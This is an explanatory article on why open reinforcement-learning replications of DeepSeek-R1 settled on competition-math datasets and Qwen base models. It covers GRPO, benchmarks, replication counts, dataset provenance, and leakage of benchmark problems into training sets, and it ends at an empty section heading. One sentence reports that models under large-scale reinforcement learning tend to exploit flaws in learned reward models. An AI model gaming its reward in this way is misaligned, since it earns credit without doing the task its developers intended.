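# Why open reinforcement-learning research on reasoning models converged on a few math datasets and base models

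## How language models are trained on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own sampled answers, using an automatic correctness check to set the reward. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics questions with a known final answer and programming exercises with tests. The method became central to open research in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers), and described how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model. Dozens of groups tried to repeat the result. Most of them trained on competition mathematics, started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and tested on the same few benchmarks. They made such similar choices partly because of how the training works, and partly because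 of what DeepSeek did and did not release.

### The models that enter training

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first phase in which developers train a model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Because a base model continues text, it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions. To make it answer reliably, developers fine-tune it on example responses and often train it further on human preferences. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

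A distilled model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replication attempts, describes the usual procedure. A team collects problems, has R1 write solutions, and discards those that fail a correctness check. It then fine-tunes a smaller model to reproduce the remaining solutions token by token, so the smaller model does no trial and error of its own.

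RLVR can start from any of these models, and the one a run starts from is called its starting checkpoint. This choice affects how to interpret the results. A distilled model can already write long, self-correcting solutions, so a run that starts from one cannot show that reinforcement learning produced them.

### One step of RLVR

Each training step begins with a problem from a fixed collection. The current model answers it several times, choosing each token with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A complete attempt, including the working and the final answer, is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. A checker, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns the reward, then scores each rollout. For math problems, the checker usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one, and for programming problems it runs the code against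 tests. A correct rollout typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the next step samples from the updated model.

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models after pretraining, uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. A rollout earns the reward if its final answer is 77, regardless of the reasoning that led there. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the reward applies to every token of a successful rollout, including those in detours and dead ends. He thought it odd to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model had learned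 something about the process.

Training models on problems with checkable answers predates R1. The name RLVR comes from a 2024 paper on the Tülu 3 model family. Lambert, who was in the group that coined it, recalls that their first choice was "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They dropped that name because a programming problem has many correct solutions, so the reward relies on a test that accepts all of them rather than on a single true answer. Earlier projects had also trained models on answers that proved correct, though on a smaller scale or with some loss of the model's other abilities.

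### How a group of answers becomes an update

A reward of 1 or 0 leaves open how strongly each rollout should move the model. DeepSeek's answer was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the prime-number question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Two strong pushes upward balance six weak pushes downward. Had only one rollout been correct, it would have received +2.65; had seven been correct, each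 would have received just +0.38, and the lone failure −2.65. The rarer outcome always carries more weight.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful for training a particular model only while that model solves it some of the time. Lambert says in *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, that before training starts many teams sample several answers to each candidate problem and keep the problems that the model solves roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, also discard groups with identical rewards during training and refill the batch with others.

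The starting checkpoint must therefore already guess correctly some of the time. Kambhampati said of R1 that there is no signal if every guess is wrong, and that DeepSeek's base model was good enough to have correct answers among its guesses. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own account, similarly reports that the base model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. It credits this exposure with supplying the plausible candidates that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

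GRPO also saves memory, which makes it attractive to laboratories with only a few processors. It derives from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean instead.

To speed up training, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. By the sixteenth update, the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. Clipping limits the effect of this difference. For each rollout, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated model by its probability when sampled. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, the rollout no longer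 moves the model further in that direction.

The band is narrow when ε is 0.2, the usual value in PPO. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. At that value, a token's probability can grow elevenfold before the limit applies, and the limit never restrains a decrease because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. They warned that a low ε cuts off the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can destabilise the run. Their objective also includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. They replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

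### Benchmarks and scores

Open RLVR studies report results on a handful of public tests. GSM8K and MATH also include training problems, so researchers can use them for both training and evaluation.

| Benchmark | Content | Size | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems at primary-school level | About 8,500 | A number |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 12,500 | A number or expression |
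| MATH-500 | A subset of MATH's test problems | 500 | As in MATH |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| Codeforces | Problems from a site that runs programming contests | No fixed set | A program that must pass hidden tests; results often appear as a contest rating |
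| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming problems, gathered continuously | 400 at its launch in 2024, more since | A program that must pass tests |

LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems so that researchers can test a model on ones newer than its training data. Researchers therefore need to report a date range with each score; DeepSeek used August 2024 to January 2025.

AIME is the most quoted of these tests and the smallest. Each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, and because a model's answers vary from sample to sample, two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than that. Researchers therefore sample each problem many times and report the average accuracy. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 responses per question for its training curve. Averaging removes much of the variation from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

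The average estimates pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Lambert gives the usual estimate for one problem, from n samples of which c are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of a model's eight answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@4 is about 79 per cent. Pass@4 shows what the model can solve when it has four tries and someone can recognise a correct answer. Majority voting takes the most common answer from many tries, so no one needs to know the correct answer to choose one.

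### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the two models it described, by applying GRPO directly to the 671-billion-parameter base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the working between prescribed tags, so the model could still learn about layout from a group of wrong answers. The researchers avoided trained reward models for these tasks because they had found that a model undergoing large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit flaws in the reward model.

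Each training step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent according to the revised paper, or to 71.0 per cent according to the first version. In both versions, majority voting raised the final figure to 86.7 per cent. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking, although nobody had supplied examples of either.

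R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers therefore began R1's training by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned again on a much larger set that included writing and factual questions, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning in which trained reward models scored helpfulness and safety. R1 reached 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and 97.3 per cent on MATH-500. Its Codeforces rating of 2,029 put it above 96.3 per cent of human participants.

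In mathematics, R1's extra training steps improved on R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on AIME and 1.4 on MATH-500. The gains were larger in programming, where the LiveCodeBench score rose from 50.0 to 65.9 per cent, and larger still in following instructions and general conversation. A group that cared mainly about mathematics scores could therefore leave out most of the pipeline, and the rest was simple enough to explain on a page.

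### What it released and what it withheld

DeepSeek published the weights (the trained parameters) of R1-Zero and R1, along with six distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, so anyone could download and run them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* singled out the permissive licence as a reason the release was important. The distilled models were strong for their size, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version scoring 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024. In DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, training the model to imitate R1 worked better than training it with reinforcement learning.

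DeepSeek kept the training data, the training code and many of the settings private. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the GRPO formula, the prompt and the reward rules for R1-Zero, but no learning rate, group size or value of ε. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek supplied more technical detail during peer review, before *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. It still did not publish the data. For most of 2025, people who wanted to repeat the experiment had to guess at much of the setup.

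About a week after DeepSeek-R1's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, announced a project to rebuild the model's unreleased training pipeline and data. A week later, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* listed several small replications by others, including TinyZero, which reproduced some of R1's behaviour with a 3-billion-parameter base model for under 30 dollars. By then, Hugging Face had also added the training algorithm GRPO to TRL, its free training library, so a newcomer could start a run with a few lines of code, a model, a set of problems and a reward function.

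Such groups could hardly use DeepSeek's own base model. Just running R1, which is the same size, took two machines with eight high-end H100 processors each, and training needs far more. Replicators had to find a set of problems with answers that a program could check, and a smaller model that could already solve some of them.

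## How far open work converged on the same data and models

Within about a hundred days of R1's release, replicators could choose from at least 16 published problem sets for RLVR. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists nine that contain mathematics, five that contain only programming problems, and two that are general.

| Subject | Sets | Names, with the number of problems listed |
|---|---|---|
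| Mathematics, alone or with another subject | 9 | Math-RLVR (773,000), Big-Math (251,000), CuratedThoughts (222,000), Open-Reasoner-Zero (129,000, with other reasoning), Skywork-OR1 (129,000, with code), DeepMath-103K (103,000), DeepScaleR (40,000), DAPO-Math-17k (17,000), LIMR (1,000) |
| Programming only | 5 | KodCode-V1 (484,000), SYNTHETIC-1's coding subset (144,000), DeepCoder (24,000), Code-r1-12k (12,000), Open-R1-CodeForces (10,000) |
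| General | 2 | Multi-Subject-RLVR (638,000), II-Thought-RL (342,000) |

The top row slightly understates the share of mathematics, since II-Thought-RL mixes it with science, code and riddles. Mathematics looks less dominant when counted by problems instead of sets, as the nine mathematics sets hold about 1.67 million of the 3.3 million problems listed, or about half. But that total is a poor guide because Math-RLVR alone, which runs from elementary to high-school level, supplies nearly half of the 1.67 million, and many problems appear in several sets, since the compilers drew on the same earlier collections. Replicators also did not need the biggest sets. The DAPO project trained on 17,000 problems, and SimpleRL-Zero on 8,000.

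Researchers had few datasets to choose from outside mathematics and programming. Multi-Subject-RLVR contains college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, but its reference answers are free text, so training needs a judge model to score responses against them.

Groups that only distilled R1 made much the same choices. Zhang and colleagues describe eight such projects besides DeepSeek's own. All eight used mathematics problems, and four added code. All eight also fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 series, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Every project reported a score on AIME 2024, seven reported one on MATH-500 and six on AIME 2025. This overlap made the projects easy to compare on mathematics but hard to compare on anything else.

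### Starting checkpoints

The survey also covers 15 replications that did use reinforcement learning. Fourteen of them started from a Qwen model or a descendant of one.

| Starting checkpoint | Replications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, SRPO, VAPO, VC-PPO | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Oat-Zero-7B, SimpleRL-Zero | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | TinyZero | 1 |
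| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned, 3B and 7B | Logic-RL, Mini-R1 | 2 |
| Qwen models distilled from R1, 1.5B to 32B | DeepScaleR-1.5B, GPG-1.5B, Light-R1-14B-DS, Skywork-OR1-32B | 4 |
| MiMo-7B, base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 1 |

Light-R1-14B-DS's developers began reinforcement learning from their own checkpoint, which they had made by further fine-tuning DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation.

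Every replication in the list that began with someone else's model used a Qwen model. The one exception to the use of Qwen is MiMo, which researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi pretrained themselves before applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into two Llama models, but all four projects that started from a distilled model chose a Qwen one.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares, a sum known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It equals 1 when one firm has the whole market and 1/n when n firms share it equally, so its reciprocal can be read as the number of equally sized firms that would give the same concentration. Treating model families as the firms and the 15 replications as the market gives

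$$H = \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.88, \qquad \frac{1}{H} \approx 1.1$$

In other words, the replications were about as diverse as if they had shared 1.1 families equally.

The same calculation shows much less concentration in the choice of checkpoint and algorithm. The 15 projects used nine distinct checkpoints, and counting each one separately lowers the index to 0.17, equivalent to about 5.8 equally used checkpoints. They also used nine algorithms. Five projects chose GRPO, three chose PPO, and the other seven each used a different variant, which gives an index of 0.18, equivalent to 5.5 equally used algorithms. So the groups varied the algorithm and the model's size but stayed within one generation of one company's models. When several of them agreed on a finding, it had usually held across different algorithms but had rarely been shown to hold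 across models with different pretraining.

These results depend on which projects Zhang and colleagues chose to list, and they describe the 15 they chose as competitive replications. A group that tried Llama, got poor results and published nothing, or published something that few people noticed, would not appear. The index therefore measures concentration among replications that worked well enough to attract attention, and it may overstate concentration among all attempts. The sample is also small. Even if the survey had drawn the projects at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Qwen's share, based on 14 out of 15, would extend down to 68 per cent, which is still a large majority.

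### Mathematics in the wider literature

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count, of benchmarks, in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. They searched about 195,000 computer-science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2023 and June 2025 for the names of 26 datasets in four domains. The mathematics datasets were GSM8K, AIME and two sets of simple word problems, ASDiv and SVAMP. The programming datasets included LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. The agentic datasets test a model on tasks that require many actions in a row, for instance on a simulated shopping site.

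A paper counted towards a domain if it mentioned that domain's datasets often enough. The reasoning was that researchers who really use a dataset introduce it, report results on it and then discuss them, so its name recurs. These are the numbers of papers with more than five mentions:

| Domain | 2023 | 2024 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 492 | 1,098 | 1,366 |
| Question answering | 292 | 652 | 558 |
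| Programming | 115 | 428 | 458 |
| Agentic tasks | 100 | 174 | 145 |
| Mathematics as a share of the four | 49% | 47% | 54% |

In the first half of 2025, there were three times as many papers on mathematics as on programming, and more than nine times as many as on agentic tasks. Mathematics papers rose from about 0.8 per cent of all computer-science papers in 2023 to 1.4 per cent in 2024 and 2.6 per cent in the first half of 2025, so their growth does not come merely from researchers posting more papers overall.

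But the bottom row of the table, calculated from the counts above it, shows that mathematics was already the largest of the four domains in 2023, with about half of the total. This makes it harder to argue that R1 turned researchers towards mathematics. The other domains were also growing quickly, and programming grew faster than mathematics in 2024. On these figures, the field already used mathematics as its main test of reasoning when R1 was released, and the share of mathematics rose by only seven points afterwards.

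The rise looks sharper under a stricter threshold, which is preferable because a plain text search for "aime" also finds "aimed". This probably explains why 12,673 papers from 2023, about a fifth of that year's total, had at least one mathematics mention, against 334 for programming. Few papers use "aimed" more than twenty times. Among papers with more than 20 mentions, the mathematics share was 43 per cent in 2023, 39 per cent in 2024 and 57 per cent in the first half of 2025. These shares are based on fewer papers (302 mathematics papers in the last period), but the jump is large and falls in the months after R1. Part of it may reflect a change of benchmark within mathematics. MATH is not among the search terms, presumably because the word is too common, so a researcher who switched from MATH to AIME would start being counted without having changed subject.

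The counts have other weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues counted a paper in every domain whose threshold it met, so the four rows overlap somewhat. The search would miss unusual spellings of a dataset's name. Their projection for the whole of 2025, 2,399 mathematics papers, does not match their stated method of doubling the half-year figure, which gives 2,732. Most importantly, they did not restrict the search to reinforcement learning, or even to papers that train a model. A paper about prompting that reports GSM8K scores throughout counts as much as a replication of R1. The figures therefore describe the habits of the replicators' wider field and are only indirect evidence about the replicators themselves.

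They also reviewed a smaller group of studies that trained language models for particular applications, and recorded where each one got its correct answers. The share that took them from existing benchmarks rose from 48.9 per cent in 2023 to 61.1 per cent in 2025, while the share that relied on data curated by people or collected from the web fell from 6.7 to 2.8 per cent. Researchers well outside RLVR were therefore also reusing public problem sets more often.

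### Llama and Qwen in research at large

The preference for Qwen was new, unlike the preference for mathematics. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted papers that named an open model family in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. They found 522 papers for Llama 2, 226 for Llama 3, 35 for Qwen and 11 for its successor, Qwen1.5. They ran their searches between September 2024 and January 2025, so the counts give a fair picture of research just before R1.

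Some of the gap comes from the method. The count stops at model families released by April 2024, which excludes Qwen2.5, the series that nearly all the replicators used. A model's name in an abstract is also weak evidence of use. Miller and colleagues read the 100 most cited Llama 2 papers and found that 58 described work that required the model's weights, such as fine-tuning. Some of the Qwen matches had nothing to do with the model. Time to gather citations explains little of the difference, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Alibaba released the first Qwen two months later. Researchers who wanted an open model to experiment on in 2024 mostly used Llama, so the replicators of early 2025 departed from common practice when they chose Qwen2.5.

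None of the 15 replications trained a Llama model, but open researchers still used Llama to help select the problems and solutions that other models learned from. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hugging Face used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge 12 per cent of the R1 solutions in its OpenR1-Math dataset, where a rule-based checker was not enough. Big-Math used two Llama models to filter out problems that were probably faulty or hopeless, dropping any that the 405-billion-parameter version could not solve in eight attempts or the 8-billion-parameter version could not solve in 64.

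Llama was still common elsewhere at the end of 2025. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* analysed the 5,290 papers presented that December at NeurIPS, the field's largest annual conference. Llama was a key element in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. These counts show researchers in each country building on the other country's models. They can't be compared directly to rank the two models, because they come from different groups of papers and the article gives no total for either model across the conference. The journalist had OpenAI's coding model Codex write the scripts and carry out the analysis, then checked as many of the results as possible by hand.

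### Downloads and derivatives

The most detailed evidence on adoption comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Qwen overtook Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

These download figures are weak evidence of which models researchers use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever any program requests a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds one. The totals also don't show which model leads at a given size. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a popular size for academic experiments, the most downloaded in May 2026 was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 152.4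 million downloads, compared with 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher who picked the most popular model of that size would have chosen Llama.

Derivatives are a closer measure of what the replicators were doing. A derivative is an uploaded model adapted from an existing one, and Lambert and Brand counted only those with more than five downloads. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. Qwen's share was 1 per cent in January 2024, spiked that June mostly because of spam, climbed after the release of Qwen2.5 in September, and stayed at 40 per cent or more from May 2025. By February 2026, Qwen had 69 per cent and Llama had 11 per cent.

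The replicators therefore shifted to Qwen like everyone else who adapted open models, but they did so sooner and to a greater extent. When Qwen accounted for over two-fifths of new derivatives, it already accounted for 14 of the 15 replications. Even its 69 per cent share of new derivatives in February 2026 corresponds to a concentration index of roughly 0.5, equivalent to about two equally used families. General popularity may have helped Qwen, but it cannot explain a share above 90 per cent in one line of research, so something about RLVR itself must have favoured these models.

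### Into 2026

Qwen's lead among derivative models was still growing in early 2026, and the figures show no sign of people returning to Llama as the model to adapt. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, written for Interconnects at the start of the year, reported that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, although Meta no longer updated it. It also described Qwen as the default choice for a range of work, including reasoning models.

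Research papers moved towards Qwen more slowly than uploads did. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model*, an unsigned count, covers 277,735 machine-learning papers posted between December 2022 and 24 August 2026. Llama's mentions in titles and abstracts peaked at 2.66 per cent of papers in the last quarter of 2024, just before R1. In the quarter that began in July 2026, the figure was 1.92 per cent for Llama and 1.30 per cent for Qwen. A mention may be only a passing comparison, and the count's uncertain origin is another reason for caution. The count also includes every kind of machine-learning paper, so a change among reinforcement-learning groups alone would barely affect it. Still, Qwen rose from almost no mentions to about two-thirds of Llama's rate. By this measure it remained the second most common choice, although the R1 replicators used almost nothing else.

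## Where the shared training problems came from

Many of the problems in the open mathematics sets came from contests and school exams. People posted them online with solutions, researchers gathered the posts into large collections, and the replicators filtered those collections into training sets. A problem had often been copied three or four times before a model was trained on it, which is why so many of the sets overlap.

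### From contests to collections

Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American company that teaches competition mathematics, was one of the main sources of these problems. Users post olympiad-level problems on its forum and discuss how to solve them. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* describes a pipeline that extracted more than 600,000 question-and-answer pairs from the forum.

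MATH and GSM8K were the standard research sets from 2021. In 2024 NuminaMath combined both with AoPS forum posts, olympiad problems, Chinese school exams and machine-written problems, about 860,000 in all. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets and trace each one to its sources. In the resulting graph of 430 datasets, 19 drew directly on MATH, 14 on GSM8K and 13 on NuminaMath. The average depth of derivation was 2.92 in mathematics and 1.05 in general-purpose data. The method misses undocumented sources, so actual reuse is probably higher.

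The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the immediate sources of the main RLVR sets:

| Training set | Problems | Immediate sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | NuminaMath 1.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 129,000 | 72,000 mainly from OpenR1-Math-220k; the rest from AIME, MATH, NuminaMath and others, plus generated puzzles |
| DeepScaleR | 40,000 | AIME 1984–2023, older AMC contests, Omni-MATH, Still |
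| Skywork-OR1, mathematics | 105,000 | Much the same as DeepScaleR, plus hard problems from NuminaMath 1.5 |
| Big-Math | 251,000 | NuminaMath, MATH, HARP, Omni-MATH |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 17,000 | AoPS, with questions altered so that every answer is a whole number |
| SYNTHETIC-1, coding | 144,000 | APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces, TACO |
| DeepCoder | 24,000 | TACO, SYNTHETIC-1, older LiveCodeBench problems |
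| Code-R1 | 12,000 | 10,000 from TACO, 2,000 from LeetCode |

AMC is the contest students take to qualify for AIME. Omni-MATH and HARP are benchmarks of contest problems. TACO, APPS and CodeContests are research collections of programming exercises with tests, and LeetCode is a practice site for programmers.

DeepCoder took problems from TACO and from SYNTHETIC-1, which had already drawn on TACO, so some problems reached its dataset by two routes. SYNTHETIC-1 is also less varied than its size suggests, because its total includes translations of Python problems into three other programming languages.

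Two papers have measured the overlap among mathematics training sets. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 13 RLVR sets with the collections they drew on, merged the copies they found, and traced over 99.7 per cent of the remaining 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources. Seven of those sources correspond to subsets of NuminaMath and, by the paper's counts, hold about 77 per cent of the problems. The pool included NuminaMath itself, so that share describes the whole supply of problems rather than what replicators trained on. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) counted 1,673,514 entries in 16 mathematics training sets but only 1,197,691 distinct texts, so at least 28 per cent of the entries were surplus copies of a problem in another set. Counting reworded copies would raise the figure.

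### Big-Math, step by step

*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for most stages of the work, so its dataset is a good one to follow. The third count below is the final total minus the rewritten questions.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Collection | 643,374 |
| Cleaning of each source, including deduplication and answer extraction | 463,426 |
| Filters on the whole pool, including decontamination and pass rate | 204,112 |
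| Addition of 47,010 rewritten multiple-choice questions | 251,122 |

The initial pool of problems combined MATH, HARP, Omni-MATH and six of NuminaMath's subsets. Chinese exam questions, olympiad problems and machine-written word problems made up 90 per cent of it.

The first round of cleaning treated each source separately. The researchers removed near-copies within the NuminaMath subsets, using a method that estimates how much text two problems share. NuminaMath stored worked solutions without a separate answer, so the researchers took each answer from the box drawn around the final result in the LaTeX typesetting code. They discarded any problem whose solution had no box or more than one. They also dropped 625 HARP problems that came with diagrams.

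In the second round, they applied 11 filters to the whole pool. String matching removed exact copies. To find near-duplicates, they used a small language model to turn each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed problems whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5 (identical texts score 1). They acknowledged that this threshold is low enough to group unrelated problems together, but they preferred losing good problems to keeping duplicates. Other filters removed problems that a rule-based program cannot grade, such as proofs.

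The pass-rate filter used the 8- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models and needed the most computation, with about 30 million rollouts from the smaller model alone. The researchers kept a problem if either model reached the stored answer at least once, and exempted the four sources that came with ready-made answers. A single success suggests that the stored answer is right, but the filter also removes sound problems that are too hard for the Llama models, which leaves fewer difficult problems in the set.

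The same rollouts provide a difficulty rating. The smaller Llama had a success rate between 20 and 80 per cent, the range Lambert describes as useful for training, on about 87,500 of the final problems (35 per cent). On another 36 per cent of the problems, its success rate was below 20 per cent. A team with a stronger model could therefore skip the easy problems and still have plenty left.

Decontamination was the weakest step. Albalak and colleagues checked the pool against only 1,000 benchmark problems, 500 from MATH and 500 from Omni-MATH, and looked only for text that was identical apart from spaces. This check and the search for exact duplicates together removed 4,229 problems.

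Finally, the researchers recovered some of the 117,018 multiple-choice questions that the filters had removed. A model can guess the answers to these without sound reasoning, so they had the larger Llama rewrite them as open-ended questions and check the results. Of the 88,983 rewrites that passed, they kept those that at least one Llama model could solve but the smaller one did not solve every time. After the general filters, 47,010 remained.

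### Why reuse was cheap

A replicator who started from one of these sets could skip most of that work. The answers were already attached, and often someone had already rated the difficulty. Skywork-OR1, for example, labelled each problem with the pass rates of models distilled from R1. With such labels, a small group could select problems of the right difficulty without first sampling millions of rollouts.

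The licences also allowed reuse. NuminaMath is released under Apache 2.0, which permits copying, modification and commercial use, and *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists the same licence for OpenThoughts, a popular fine-tuning set. But the people who compiled such collections had seldom written the problems. The same paper used the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems only for testing because their Hugging Face pages state no licence.

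On 2 January 2025, just before R1's release, Art of Problem Solving (AoPS, 2025) asked Hugging Face to take down the MATH dataset on copyright grounds. The company had compared MATH with Alcumus, its online practice system, and found that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems matched almost exactly. It said that its staff had written some of the problems and all of the solutions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) had attributed the problems to the Mathematical Association of America and argued that the association had forfeited its rights by letting companies such as AoPS sell its problems for decades. That argument concerns only the association's own problems, so it does not cover the problems and solutions that AoPS said its staff had written.

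AoPS also asked for the removal of datasets derived from MATH, including any that did not name it as a source. By early February, evaluation tasks that loaded MATH from Hugging Face had broken, according to a GitHub thread started by the user Chenxi622. One contributor to the thread attributed this to the complaint. Neither document records that Hugging Face removed the dataset, though the broken tasks would be consistent with a removal. Researchers could still get the problems from other copies, and Huang and colleagues were using MATH-500 in 2026.

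### Benchmark problems in the training sets

When researchers build datasets from each other's collections, a benchmark problem that enters one can spread to the rest. *Light-R1* (2025), from one of the replication teams, compares eight public datasets with MATH-500 and reports 325 matching prompts in Open-Reasoner-Zero, 196 in DeepScaleR, 125 in Bespoke-Stratos, 100 in OpenThoughts and 10 in OpenR1-Math-220k. If each of the 325 matched a different problem, Open-Reasoner-Zero would contain 65 per cent of the benchmark. None of the eight datasets had prompts matching AIME 2024 or 2025.

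Some leaks happen because developers take training problems from a benchmark. Omni-MATH has no official split between training and test problems. DeepScaleR's developers used it for training, and Albalak and colleagues kept 2,478 of its problems in Big-Math after setting 500 aside for testing. Li and colleagues found 79 per cent of Omni-MATH in DeepScaleR and 58 per cent in Big-Math. They also found 38 per cent in Caco-1.3M, whose compilers had drawn on those two sets but not on Omni-MATH directly. One benchmark can also contain problems from another. Huang and colleagues show a DeepScaleR problem, taken from Omni-MATH, that differs from a MATH-500 problem only in formatting.

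Few teams reported checking for this. Zhang and colleagues describe nine projects, including DeepSeek's, that fine-tuned models on R1-style solutions. They credit only Light-R1 and LIMO with explicitly documenting proper decontamination against the popular benchmarks, but they also mention a decontamination step for s1K-1.1, so the count is two or three out of nine.

The amount of leakage found depends heavily on what counts as a match. Huang and colleagues compared their pool with 14 benchmarks, including Omni-MATH and HARP, counted pairs with a similarity of at least 90 per cent, and found 36,148 leaked problems. Xin tested several matching rules against six benchmarks and had reviewers label a sample of the flagged pairs without knowing which rule had flagged them. Exact matching would remove only 82 entries from the 16 training sets. It caught just 7 per cent of the confirmed matches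 in the part of the sample that Xin held back for testing, which suggests that Big-Math's check missed many matches. A similarity threshold of 0.80 would remove 16,067 entries, but 52 of the 59 removals that reviewers examined were different problems from the benchmark problems they had been matched with. The most reliable rule combined text matching with a judge model and flagged 1,314 entries, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the data, though the six benchmarks contain only 1,949 problems in total.

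It is less clear that these leaks raised scores. RLVR never shows a model the stored solution, so a leaked problem gives it practice but no solution to copy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepScaleR with and without the leaked problems. The model averaged 24.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks with them and 26.1 per cent without. For DAPO-Math-17k, the figures were 29.4 and 29.6 per cent. Each comparison appears to use a single pair of runs, so the small gains from removing the leaked problems may be noise, but a large benefit from keeping them would probably have shown up. The results also provide little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on leaked problems with full solutions, or of benchmark text in Qwen's pretraining.

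### DeepMath-103K and the cost of new problems

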